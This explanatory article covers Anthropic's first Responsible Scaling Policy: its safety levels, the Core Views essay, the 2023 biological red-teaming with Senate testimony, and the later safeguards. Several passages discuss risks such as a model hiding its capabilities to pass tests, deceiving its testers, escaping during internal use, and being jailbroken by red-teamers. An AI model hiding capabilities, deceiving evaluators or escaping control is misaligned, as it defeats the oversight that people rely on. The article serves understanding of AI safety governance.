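# Anthropic's First Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023): How It Was Designed, What It Said and How It Was Received

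## What the policy was and the situation in which it appeared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public commitment about the conditions under which the company will train and release more powerful AI models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. The company makes the Claude family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to answer questions and write prose and code. It published version 1.0 of the policy on 19 September 2023, and the policy took effect the same day. In the 22-page document, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, set out safety measures for the levels it felt able to define, and committed to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to safeguard them.

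The policy was voluntary. No American law in 2023 required developers to run safety tests in order to train a language model, and Anthropic's own board approved the text, according to the accompanying announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a voluntary framework when it released a later version more than two years afterwards. Since 2023, however, frameworks of this kind have become a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

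Nothing changed for customers when the policy was announced. Its commitments mostly concerned how Anthropic would test and develop future, stronger versions of Claude, and Anthropic assured businesses in the announcement that their access would continue as before. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. Anthropic rewrote the whole text in February 2026. The version in force in December 2026 is 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

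### Scaling, weights and tests

"Scaling" usually means making a model bigger and training it on more data with more computing power, or "compute". A footnote in Anthropic's policy extends the term to any broad increase in a system's capabilities, whether from more compute in training or from better algorithms. A promise to pause scaling in this sense therefore also stops a developer from reaching a dangerous model through better training on the same hardware, which a limit on compute alone would allow.

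Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are for practical purposes the model. Someone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and without the developer knowing. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples to change its behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, but an attacker can use it just as well to remove those refusals. Anthropic estimated that an attacker could almost certainly do this for less than one percent of the cost of the original training.

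The policy uses two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, regardless of whether it normally would. This is difficult because a model can fail a test on dangerous biology simply by declining to answer, and Anthropic listed this as a way for an evaluation to miss a real danger. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model. Where the policy makes red-teaming a condition of release, they attack the model as users would encounter it, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on. A model could therefore show dangerous capabilities in an evaluation and still pass red-teaming if its safeguards held.

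### What counted as a catastrophe

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risk, by which it meant the risk of large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of this scale, and added in a footnote that the worst cases could be considerably worse.

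This definition excludes bias, toxic output, misinformation, customer privacy and ordinary product reliability, which were covered by other work at the company that Anthropic described as complementary. It also excludes harms to which AI contributes only indirectly, though Anthropic called these important. For example, machine-written text might slowly degrade a country's public debate until its institutions stopped functioning. The losses could easily exceed a hundred billion dollars, but they would come about through a long social process.

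The word "directly" is important to this definition, but it is a bit ambiguous. If a terrorist group makes a pathogen with a model's help, people still make and release it. Anthropic plainly wanted to include that case, since it lists misuse first among its sources of risk, so "directly caused" has to cover a model that gave a human attacker decisive help. The requirement that the catastrophe would not have happened without the model is probably the more useful part of the definition, because it focuses on what the model adds beyond the search engines and textbooks that an attacker already has.

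Version 3.4 of the policy no longer uses these figures. In it, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It handles numerical thresholds in laws such as SB-53 in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic saw at least two general sources of danger within the 2023 definition. The more familiar one was misuse. AI is a dual-use technology, and people might deliberately use it to do large-scale harm, for example by getting help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other source was autonomy and replication. Even if no one intended harm, a sufficiently capable system might spread copies of itself and, because methods for steering such systems are imperfect, act against the intentions of its builders or users. Anthropic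 expected to revise both ideas as it learned more.

### Using a model and merely having one

The policy divides its safety measures differently, into those for deployment risks, which arise when people actively use a model, and those for containment risks, which arise from merely possessing it.

Suppose a model could guide a moderately skilled person through producing a biological weapon. Anthropic offers it through a website, trains it to refuse such requests, and runs a second program that scans conversations for signs of weapons work. These are deployment measures, and if they hold up against determined testers, the company has dealt with the danger from its users. Then a thief copies the weights. The scanning program remains on Anthropic's servers, some inexpensive fine-tuning removes the refusals, and the thief can get the help that customers were refused. Deployment measures do not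 address this danger. Better protection of the weights would have helped, and the company needed it from the moment the weights existed, even if it had never released the model.

That is why Anthropic attached the two sets of measures to different decisions. Containment measures govern whether Anthropic may train a model or continue training it, while deployment measures govern whether anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, may use it. The policy counts malicious employees, and employees whose accounts an outsider has taken over, among the deployment risks, along with members of the public who query the model through a website or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model).

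The policy gives two examples of a containment risk. The first is theft of a model by someone who wants a weapon of mass destruction, and the second is a model that escapes on its own during internal use. The second fits the category less well, because a model has to be running to escape, and a company that runs a model is doing more than possessing it. Grouping the two still makes practical sense, because in either case the developer can no longer filter the escaped or stolen copy's output or switch it off.

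The division between containment and deployment is therefore separate from the one between misuse and autonomy. A model that helps a terrorist is being misused in either case, but this is a failure of containment if the model was stolen and a failure of deployment if the terrorist is a paying customer. Readers of the policy who confuse the two distinctions tend to conclude that a company can make a dangerous model safe by not selling it. The containment measures exist because an unsold model can still be dangerous, for example if someone steals it.

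### The biosafety analogy

Anthropic called its categories AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous organisms. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms, and a laboratory may not keep an organism without the precautions it requires. Students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench at level 1, while researchers at level 4 work on agents such as the Ebola virus in sealed laboratories, often wearing suits with their own air supply.

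The policy adopts that last rule in particular, and it also borrows the way people talk about biosafety levels. Strictly speaking, a biosafety level specifies what the laboratory must have. Anthropic likewise meant an ASL to be a set of measures, but accepted that people would loosely say "an ASL-2 model" when they meant a model that required ASL-2 measures. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

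The analogy fails at the top of the scale, as Anthropic acknowledged. Scientists have studied the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels and know roughly how they spread and what stops them, but the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built, so there was nothing to examine and no record of accidents to learn from. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". The launch announcement contrasted the "relatively stable" biosafety system with Anthropic's own, which the company expected to correct repeatedly.

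The policy defines only the nearest levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3. It commits Anthropic to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, rather than guessing at the measures in advance. Anthropic called these iterative commitments. The approach is candid, but it meant that in 2023 nobody outside the company, and presumably nobody inside it, could know how strict the rules for the most dangerous systems would be.

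The document gives less attention to another difference. Government agencies issue the biosafety standards for laboratories to follow, while Anthropic wrote the AI levels for itself and decided which of them its models belonged to.

Specifying safeguards for models that did not yet exist did prove difficult. Anthropic now reserves the term ASL for the protections around its existing models. For future capabilities, it has replaced fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", with descriptions of the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

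### The year around it

The policy came out in the middle of a crowded twelve months for the company and for AI regulation generally.

- March 2023: Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay on why it took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and released the first Claude.
- July 2023: Anthropic released Claude 2.
- 21 July 2023: The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from Anthropic and six other AI companies.
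- Late July 2023: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and warned about AI and biological weapons.
- 1 August 2023: ARC Evals, the testing group whose general idea of a responsible scaling policy Anthropic adopted, published a report on how well language models could act on their own.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published the policy.
- November 2023: The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
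- March 2024: Anthropic released Claude 3, the first new generation of its models since the policy had taken effect.

The policy most closely resembled the July commitments, and Anthropic acknowledged that its deployment measures for existing models overlapped with them substantially. For Claude 2, a good part of the policy therefore restated promises the company had already made. The new material concerned models that did not exist yet. Anthropic thought the stricter ASL-3 requirements could start to apply within a year or two and warned that meeting them would take substantial effort and money.

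Version 1.0 stayed in force for almost thirteen months. Anthropic dates its replacement, version 2.0, to 15 October 2024.

### How the document runs

The text opens by defining catastrophic risk. The "Framework" section then introduces the levels, the distinction between deployment and containment, and the two sources of danger. The next section, "Initial Commitments", has a one-page table that lists each level's dangerous capabilities beside the measures they require. The table is the best part to read for a quick overview. The next two sections cover ASL-2 and then ASL-3, listing each level's capabilities, containment measures and deployment measures.

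After setting out what must be true of a model, the document explains how the company will keep track of it. "Procedural Commitments" covers who may change the policy, who reports to whom and what Anthropic will publish. "Evaluation Protocol" covers when to test and what to do when a test gives a warning. The main text ends with "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", which Anthropic labelled as speculation.

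The appendices begin on page 16 with a version history, followed by the tests for autonomous capabilities, the tests for misuse and the security commitments. The autonomy appendix is about five pages long and the misuse appendix only about one, although biological weapons were the first danger that Anthropic had set out to measure. When it published the policy, Anthropic was still developing the misuse tests with outside biosecurity experts. It conceded that these tests were fundamentally difficult and that disagreements remained about which threats to test for.

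## Why Anthropic wanted such a policy: the "Core Views" essay and the company's stated motives

Anthropic set out the beliefs behind the policy six months before publishing it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long essay published on 8 March, explains why the company exists. The essay's central claim is that very capable AI might arrive within a decade, that nobody knows how to make it safe, and that the people who want to find out have to build some of it themselves.

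### The argument of the essay

Anthropic's reasoning began with a forecast about AI progress, which depends on data, computing power and algorithms. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws", regularities that let a developer predict how much a model will improve as it gets bigger and trains on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly because of those results.

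According to a footnote, GPT-3 used roughly 250 times more compute than its predecessor, GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used another 50 times more than GPT-3. It expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years. Under scaling laws, the gain in performance depends on the multiple by which compute grows, so the coming jump would be larger than either of the earlier ones. Many people at Anthropic felt that it could bring human-level performance on most tasks. A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year, so the forecast already assumed a considerable slowdown, and it left out any improvement in algorithms.

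Anthropic drew a fairly modest conclusion from these numbers, putting the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. It admitted that the step from compute to capability rested on intuition. Elsewhere in the essay, it said that its picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, though its line of work might bias it. The rest of the argument needs only the 10 percent figure, since a one-in-ten chance of something this large is reason enough to prepare. The forecast has held up well so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another.

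The essay then argued that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. People who supervise a system more competent than themselves are like a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic also thought that some problems might appear only once a system understood its own situation well enough to deceive people, in which case success with current models would reveal little about later ones. Rapid progress would make matters worse if it set off races in which companies or countries deployed systems they had no good reason to trust.

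Anthropic did not claim to know how hard the safety problem was, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are close to sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, and Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives the feedback based on written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and to persuade the world's institutions to stop development.

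The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios may look alike until very late. A model that behaves well in every test might be safe, or it might only have learned how to pass. Anthropic concluded that it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

The last step was the contentious one. Anthropic held that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable models available. It argued that the worst problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some promising safety methods work only on large models. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how a method holds up as models grow, and if large models are dangerous, someone needs to have one to show it. In Anthropic's view, paying for access to another company's model would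 not be enough, because research on a model's internals or training requires having the model in-house.

Anthropic conceded that this created a difficult trade-off. Research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But if the most careful researchers always worked on systems far behind the frontier, work that Anthropic considered vital would be much slower.

### From the essay to a rule for stopping

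"Core Views" anticipates the policy directly after discussing this trade-off. Anthropic said that it planned to make "externally legible" commitments in the near future. It would build models above a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards for them, and it would let an outside organisation judge both what its models could do and how safe they were.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, repeated whole passages of the essay in his December 2023 statement to the US Senate and then presented the policy (Kaplan, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). He did not explain how the essay led to the policy, but the connection is easy enough to reconstruct.

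Anthropic had decided to build models that it thought might become dangerous, but it also thought there might be models nobody should build. It therefore needed a way to tell whether to build a given model. A fixed schedule would not work, because particular skills do not emerge predictably, even though compute grows predictably. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, explained the problem by imagining a car industry in which any new car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer in that position would have to test often and decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result.

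So the essay supports a rule that depends on capabilities, but its support for a published, binding one is weaker. Someone could accept every premise and still leave each decision to the managers at the time. The argument for binding them needs the further premise that they will be under pressure to carry on, and Anthropic said very little in the essay about its own incentives. The premises also allow for a stricter policy than the one Anthropic adopted. A company could, for example, stay one generation behind its competitors and still do much of the research that Anthropic described.

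A threshold rule also relies on tests, which may be unreliable in the pessimistic scenario. If a model can look safe until it is very powerful, it can also stay below a threshold by hiding what it can do. Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of training, discussed this in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in May 2024. He hoped that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and fail, which would warn the company, but said this was not certain.

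The policy is also in some tension with the essay's attitude to plans. Anthropic endorsed the saying that planning is indispensable but plans are useless, and said that it had little attachment to its own research plans. That is sensible for research, but a promise to stop is only worth something if the company keeps it when it becomes inconvenient.

### The objection that Anthropic feeds the race

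Readers of the essay objected that a company worried about the danger of races between developers seems to make things worse by entering one. In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked what purpose Claude's public release served, since its only effect would apparently be to increase "arms race dynamics". The commenter added that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, Anthropic should say so explicitly. The discussion also covered why Google, a for-profit company, would invest $300 million in Anthropic.

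Andy Matuschak made a broader version of the complaint in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay. He found no discussion of the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to go faster. He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

The essay partly answers this. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. It had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. This restraint was real and presumably put the company at some disadvantage, but it lasted only until others had nearly caught up.

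Joseph gave a fuller answer in 2024. He accepted that Anthropic's presence adds some pressure, but thought the success of ChatGPT had already created so much that it was unclear how much Anthropic contributed. He imagined Anthropic dissolving and all its staff going to work for its competitors, and did not believe the industry would then slow down or become more cautious. He weighed the added pressure against the benefits of Anthropic's safety research, its policy work, its useful products and its example to other companies. He also recalled a crisis before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, when one of the company's safety leads and most of his team spent two weeks on a research project that Joseph's own team had no capacity for. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety researchers also considered it critical to stay at the frontier.

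This answer requires Anthropic to be both influential and unimportant. If other companies would hardly notice its disappearance, it is not obvious why they would follow its example. Amodei addressed this problem more directly in November 2026, when he wrote that a company sets a more powerful example when it leads, that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly. The policy does not resolve the tension, because it let Anthropic scale as fast as it liked as long as a model stayed below the next threshold or the safeguards were ready.

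### What the company said at the time

Anthropic's statements from 2023 are the best evidence of what it wanted, because it made them before it knew how the policy would turn out. Its launch announcement mostly emphasized incentives. The policy could force Anthropic to pause training, but a pause would also give it a direct reason to solve the safety problem so that it could resume scaling. In the meantime, it could use the strongest models the policy allowed as research tools. If all the leading developers adopted such a system, they would compete to solve safety problems, which Anthropic called a "race to the top".

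At the summit, Amodei described how the company had tried to make the policy matter internally. He had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, written several drafts from scratch and proposed the system of safety levels himself. Another co-founder had spent half their time on it over the same period. Anthropic then turned the safeguards into product and research requirements, so that missing a safety deadline would affect its ability to train models and ship products on time. Several teams had to greatly increase their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

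Joseph's models might trigger the safety teams' deadline. He said that about once a week someone from one of those teams asked him when ASL-3 would arrive, because the deadline depended on a capability and nobody could put a date on it. By then 8 percent of the staff worked on security. He liked that the policy's test was whether the safeguards worked, not how hard the company tried or how much it spent.

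Joseph also had a political argument for the policy. Many people doubted that AI models would ever be capable of causing a catastrophe and saw no point in precautions. They could still agree that certain precautions should follow if a test showed a model could do a particular dangerous thing. A sceptic who expects the test never to be positive loses nothing by agreeing. He admitted that some sceptics would not bother even with this, but he saw considerable support among the large AI companies.

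The policy was meant to work partly through commercial interests, since the threat of having to hold back the next model would motivate only a company that badly wanted to sell it. Anthropic had reasons to sell. In the month the policy was published, Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion, and Claude was to join the AI products on Amazon's cloud platform, according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. The launch announcement included an assurance to business customers, probably because they could easily have worried about their supply when they read that Anthropic might stop training its models.

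The same interests give the company a reason to loosen the policy once it starts to cost money. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Joseph, he answered mainly that anyone who wanted to skip the policy would have to persuade the board, the leadership and the staff. He expected his own team to refuse if he told them to ignore it. He agreed that strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

Anthropic also wanted other companies to adopt similar policies. Kaplan said in October 2023 that he hoped competitors would, and *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, expressed the same hope for all frontier developers. Amodei told the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation and should not replace it. He did not want governments to write Anthropic's text into law, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped they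 would build proper testing and auditing regimes from the best elements of several companies' policies.

### What it said in 2026

In February 2026, when it released version 3.0, Anthropic gave a tidier account of what the original policy had been for. It described four mechanisms:

- An internal forcing function. Anthropic would have to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and would therefore build them faster.
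- A race to the top. Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform new laws.
- More consensus about risk. When a model reached a dangerous capability, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act too.
- Later coordination with governments. Some safeguards for the most capable models would probably be beyond any single company, and Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger clearly enough to help.

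The first two closely match what the company said in 2023. The third has a basis in the essay, where Anthropic planned to sound the alarm if the evidence turned out badly, but neither the launch announcement nor the summit remarks described the thresholds as occasions to rally everyone else. The fourth is harder to find in the 2023 statements. Amodei asked governments for oversight that year, but he did not tell the summit that Anthropic would need their help to meet its own higher standards. People at the company may well have thought it would, but Anthropic set out this mechanism while explaining why it could not meet those standards alone, so the recollection calls for a little caution.

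The meaning of "race to the top" has also shifted. In the 2023 version, companies would compete to solve safety problems because their own rules stopped them from scaling until they did. That requires all the main developers to adopt rules that actually bind them. The version Amodei described in November 2026 requires much less. A company does something responsible, some good job candidates choose to work there because of it, and the companies they turned down become interested in doing the same. Amodei encourages this by asking new recruits to tell those companies which practice made the difference.

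Holden Karnofsky, who worked with ARC Evals in 2023 to develop the general idea of responsible scaling policies, remembers three goals for them: to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulation could later adopt, and to build common knowledge about the risks and what to do about them. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal. These goals overlap heavily with Anthropic's list, but Karnofsky thinks that creating urgency never depended on ironclad commitments, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had set in public. Amodei described a stronger pressure in 2023, when a missed deadline was to hold up training and products. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, which dropped the firmer commitments, so he has a stake in how people remember the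 first version.

In 2026, Anthropic judged that the first two mechanisms had worked and the other two largely had not. It credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, in this case mainly about chemical and biological weapons. It had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. Anthropic's account of what worked is fairly convincing because it is specific, although only people inside the company can judge what would have happened without the policy.

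The claim that other companies followed Anthropic's lead is harder to assess. Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023, but DeepMind's not until May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. The companies also faced pressure from government, not just from competition. As Kaplan told the Senate, senior British officials were calling on other developers to propose similar policies, and the report he cited dates from six days after Anthropic's launch. Some companies may have acted mainly because a government asked them to, although Anthropic had at least given the officials an example to point to.

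The consensus about risk that Anthropic had hoped for did not really develop. The thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected, and a company has a weak case for telling others to act if it is unsure whether its own model has crossed one. Governments moved slowly, and political attention shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. This left Anthropic alone with requirements that it doubted any one company could meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would likely require help from the national security community.

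By November 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and limits on how fast AI systems may be used to improve AI. He noted that a White House accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedding evaluators. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators, who were to have employee-like access, well beyond the external evaluation it had promised in the "Core Views" essay.

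## The 2023 biological red-teaming and the Senate testimony

The "Core Views" essay had argued, mainly from trends in computing power, that dangerous AI might arrive soon. In the first half of 2023 Anthropic looked for more direct evidence in biology. It described this work in a post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023. Dario Amodei had presented the results to a US Senate subcommittee the day before. Much of the policy's language on misuse comes from this study, which also led to a forecast specific enough to compare with later events.

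### How the experts tested the model

Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of Anthropic's model, including help with designing and acquiring weapons. Anthropic thought any project of this kind would need at least 100 hours of combined work from subject experts and language-model specialists, partly because the experts have to learn how to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse.

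The experts used a secure interface built for the project. It did not include the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic runs on its public products, because these could have hidden what the model was able to do.

Anthropic and the experts began by defining threat models, descriptions of how someone might cause harm. They asked what kind of information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate the model would have to be and how often. Anthropic pointed out that an attacker usually needs many accurate pieces of information that fit together, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model could help someone cause harm.

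Suppose, for illustration, that a project requires ten pieces of information and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. Someone who relies on it entirely has about a 3 percent chance of getting all ten right. If the model improves to 95 percent, the chance rises to about 60 percent. A real attacker could check some of the answers elsewhere, so the true relationship is less steep, but a modest improvement in reliability can still make an almost useless model useful to an attacker.

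### What they found

Anthropic reported that the best models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied, but not in all. Anthropic also reported indications that larger models were more capable, and expected that access to tools could further improve models' abilities in biology.

Anthropic concluded from the red-teaming that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. It considered both effects small but growing fairly quickly, and worried that the danger could become real within two to three years.

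The comparison with the internet is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up over a search engine as a very important future experiment. It described no test in which some people attempted a task with the model and others without it, so in July 2023 the claim seems to have depended on experts' judgement of the model's answers. Anthropic also gave no figures for the trend across model sizes, on which its forecast depends heavily.

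The project also tested two kinds of mitigation. Fairly simple changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, which meaningfully reduced its harmful output. Classifier-based filters made it harder to extract a chain of expert-level information. Anthropic had already added both to its public model but warned that they would not help if someone else released the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

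### The hearing

On 25 July Amodei appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, while highly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity were a long-term risk. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction.

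He told the senators that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this was one of the things then keeping people safe. In the study, existing AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI systems would be able to fill in all of them, which would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

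In the written testimony, this forecast applied only if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. Amodei left that condition out of his opening statement, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The omission is important because it turned a forecast about what an unprotected model could do into a prediction that attacks would become feasible for many more people whatever companies did. He returned to the conditional version later in the hearing, when he said that restraints had to be ready for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

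The biological warning attracted the most attention. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported concern among Democrats and Republicans.

Amodei made three recommendations:

- Secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment and chips to the trained models themselves. Companies like Anthropic should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards for storing their models.
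- Require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests, both at regular checkpoints during training and before release, with national security risks as the top priority. Amodei accepted that this could slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown might be necessary.
- Fund the science of measuring AI systems. He suggested that NIST, the US government's standards institute, should oversee the testing, and he supported a proposed national research facility for AI.

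The other recommendations depend on the third. Amodei told the subcommittee that if nobody could measure a risk, regulating it would be a rubber stamp. He also expected that developers would at some point test a system, decide it was safe and be wrong.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He recalled Amodei mentioning a company that had used graduate students for the work that Anthropic gave to biosecurity experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the rules could change when a trusted test turned out to be bad. Blumenthal thought the exchange showed why voluntary commitments without specifics, such as those the White House had just announced, were not enough.

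### What passed into the policy

Anthropic published the policy eight weeks later. It was also voluntary but more specific, and several of its details come directly from the study and the hearing.

The clearest case is the definition of ASL-2, the level to which Anthropic assigned its existing models. The policy's table gives the example of a system that can provide information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". The policy thus made a category out of what Amodei had told the Senate about the models of the day. Anthropic also cited the red-teaming when it warned that the next generation of models might pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

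Anthropic focused first on biological weapons in its testing for misuse, and planned to develop threat models and tests for other weapons and for cyberattacks later. It also took its standard for judging a model from the study's findings. In July, it had reported that models sometimes gave sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed knowledge, though in most areas not frequently. In September, it said it was looking for models that gave help at a level of "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse. The remark about graduate students also has a parallel in the policy, which calls for world-class experts "rather than students" in the red-teaming before an ASL-3 release.

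The appendix on misuse turns the method of the study into a sequence to follow for each kind of threat:

- Threat model. Anthropic and outside experts work out who might attempt what kind of attack, why and how, and estimate its likelihood and consequences. They also consider how much AI affects the threat, which helps them decide what to work on first.
- Capability. They decide which new abilities in a model would raise the risk unacceptably above today's level. They therefore have to define today's level, and also how large an increase counts as significant.
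- Evaluation. They look for something measurable that indicates a model has the ability or will gain it with further scaling. This becomes the warning-sign evaluation, which is meant to trigger before the model is actually dangerous.

For cyberattacks, for example, the threat model might be a criminal group that wants to shut down hospitals across a country for ransom. The capability might be finding software flaws that the group couldn't find by itself, and the evaluation might be a set of programs with known flaws for the model to discover. The order matters because a test written first tends to measure whatever is easy to measure. If a biology exam covers only what is already in textbooks, a model could do very well on it without helping an attacker at all.

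For biology, Anthropic intended to work through the sequence with a written report and a series of workshops. The appendix was therefore a plan for making a test, with no questions, passing score or estimate of the current risk. Anthropic was open about this and acknowledged that people disagreed even about what increase in risk was meaningful.

### What stayed unpublished

Anthropic considered the details of the study highly sensitive, and the July post leaves out the test questions, the scores, the areas in which the model did well, and the names and number of the experts. Anthropic said in the policy that it was not yet publishing the more systematic work that followed either. The company briefed US officials, research institutes and other AI companies, and Amodei offered senators private briefings. He reported that all the officials found the results "disquieting".

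There is good reason for secrecy here, because a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers well would help an attacker. Anthropic had been much more open about ordinary red-teaming. According to its *Red teaming and model evaluations*, others had downloaded one of its free datasets hundreds of thousands of times. Fortune (2024) described a continuing debate over how much to disclose, since openness improves understanding of the models but may also help adversaries.

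The secrecy still left outsiders unable to tell whether "sometimes" meant one answer in a hundred or one in three, or whether the trend with model size was steep. Nobody outside the briefings could check the extrapolation that produced the two-to-three-year forecast, and Anthropic then relied on the same work in its policy to place its models below the dangerous level. Anthropic could perhaps have withheld the questions and published only total scores for models of different sizes, which would have given an attacker very little information. It did recognise the problem, and called for impartial third parties that could handle sensitive information and carry out such evaluations.

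### The safeguards of May 2025

Amodei's forecast pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, slightly before that period began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the protections in advance because it believed its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

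This is weaker than confirmation of the forecast, because Anthropic said in the announcement that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required the protections. The version of the policy then in force required them both for a model that reached a dangerous threshold and for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but in May 2025 it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It left open the possibility of removing the protections later.

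The safeguards resemble those tried in the 2023 study. The new classifiers work in real time and block only a narrow range of CBRN content. Anthropic aimed them at "universal" jailbreaks, which let an attacker consistently extract long chains of useful information, and did not try to stop people from obtaining single, commonly available facts. This focus follows from the study's observation that an attacker needs many correct pieces of information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find weaknesses in the classifiers and planned to train new ones on jailbreaks similar to those it discovered.

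Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Some were standard practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, copying them out would take a long time, and the unusual traffic would give Anthropic a chance to notice and block the transfer.

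### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

On written tests, models improved about as quickly as Amodei had forecast. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals. A chatbot could now provide knowledge that had required a specialist, at least when answering exam questions.

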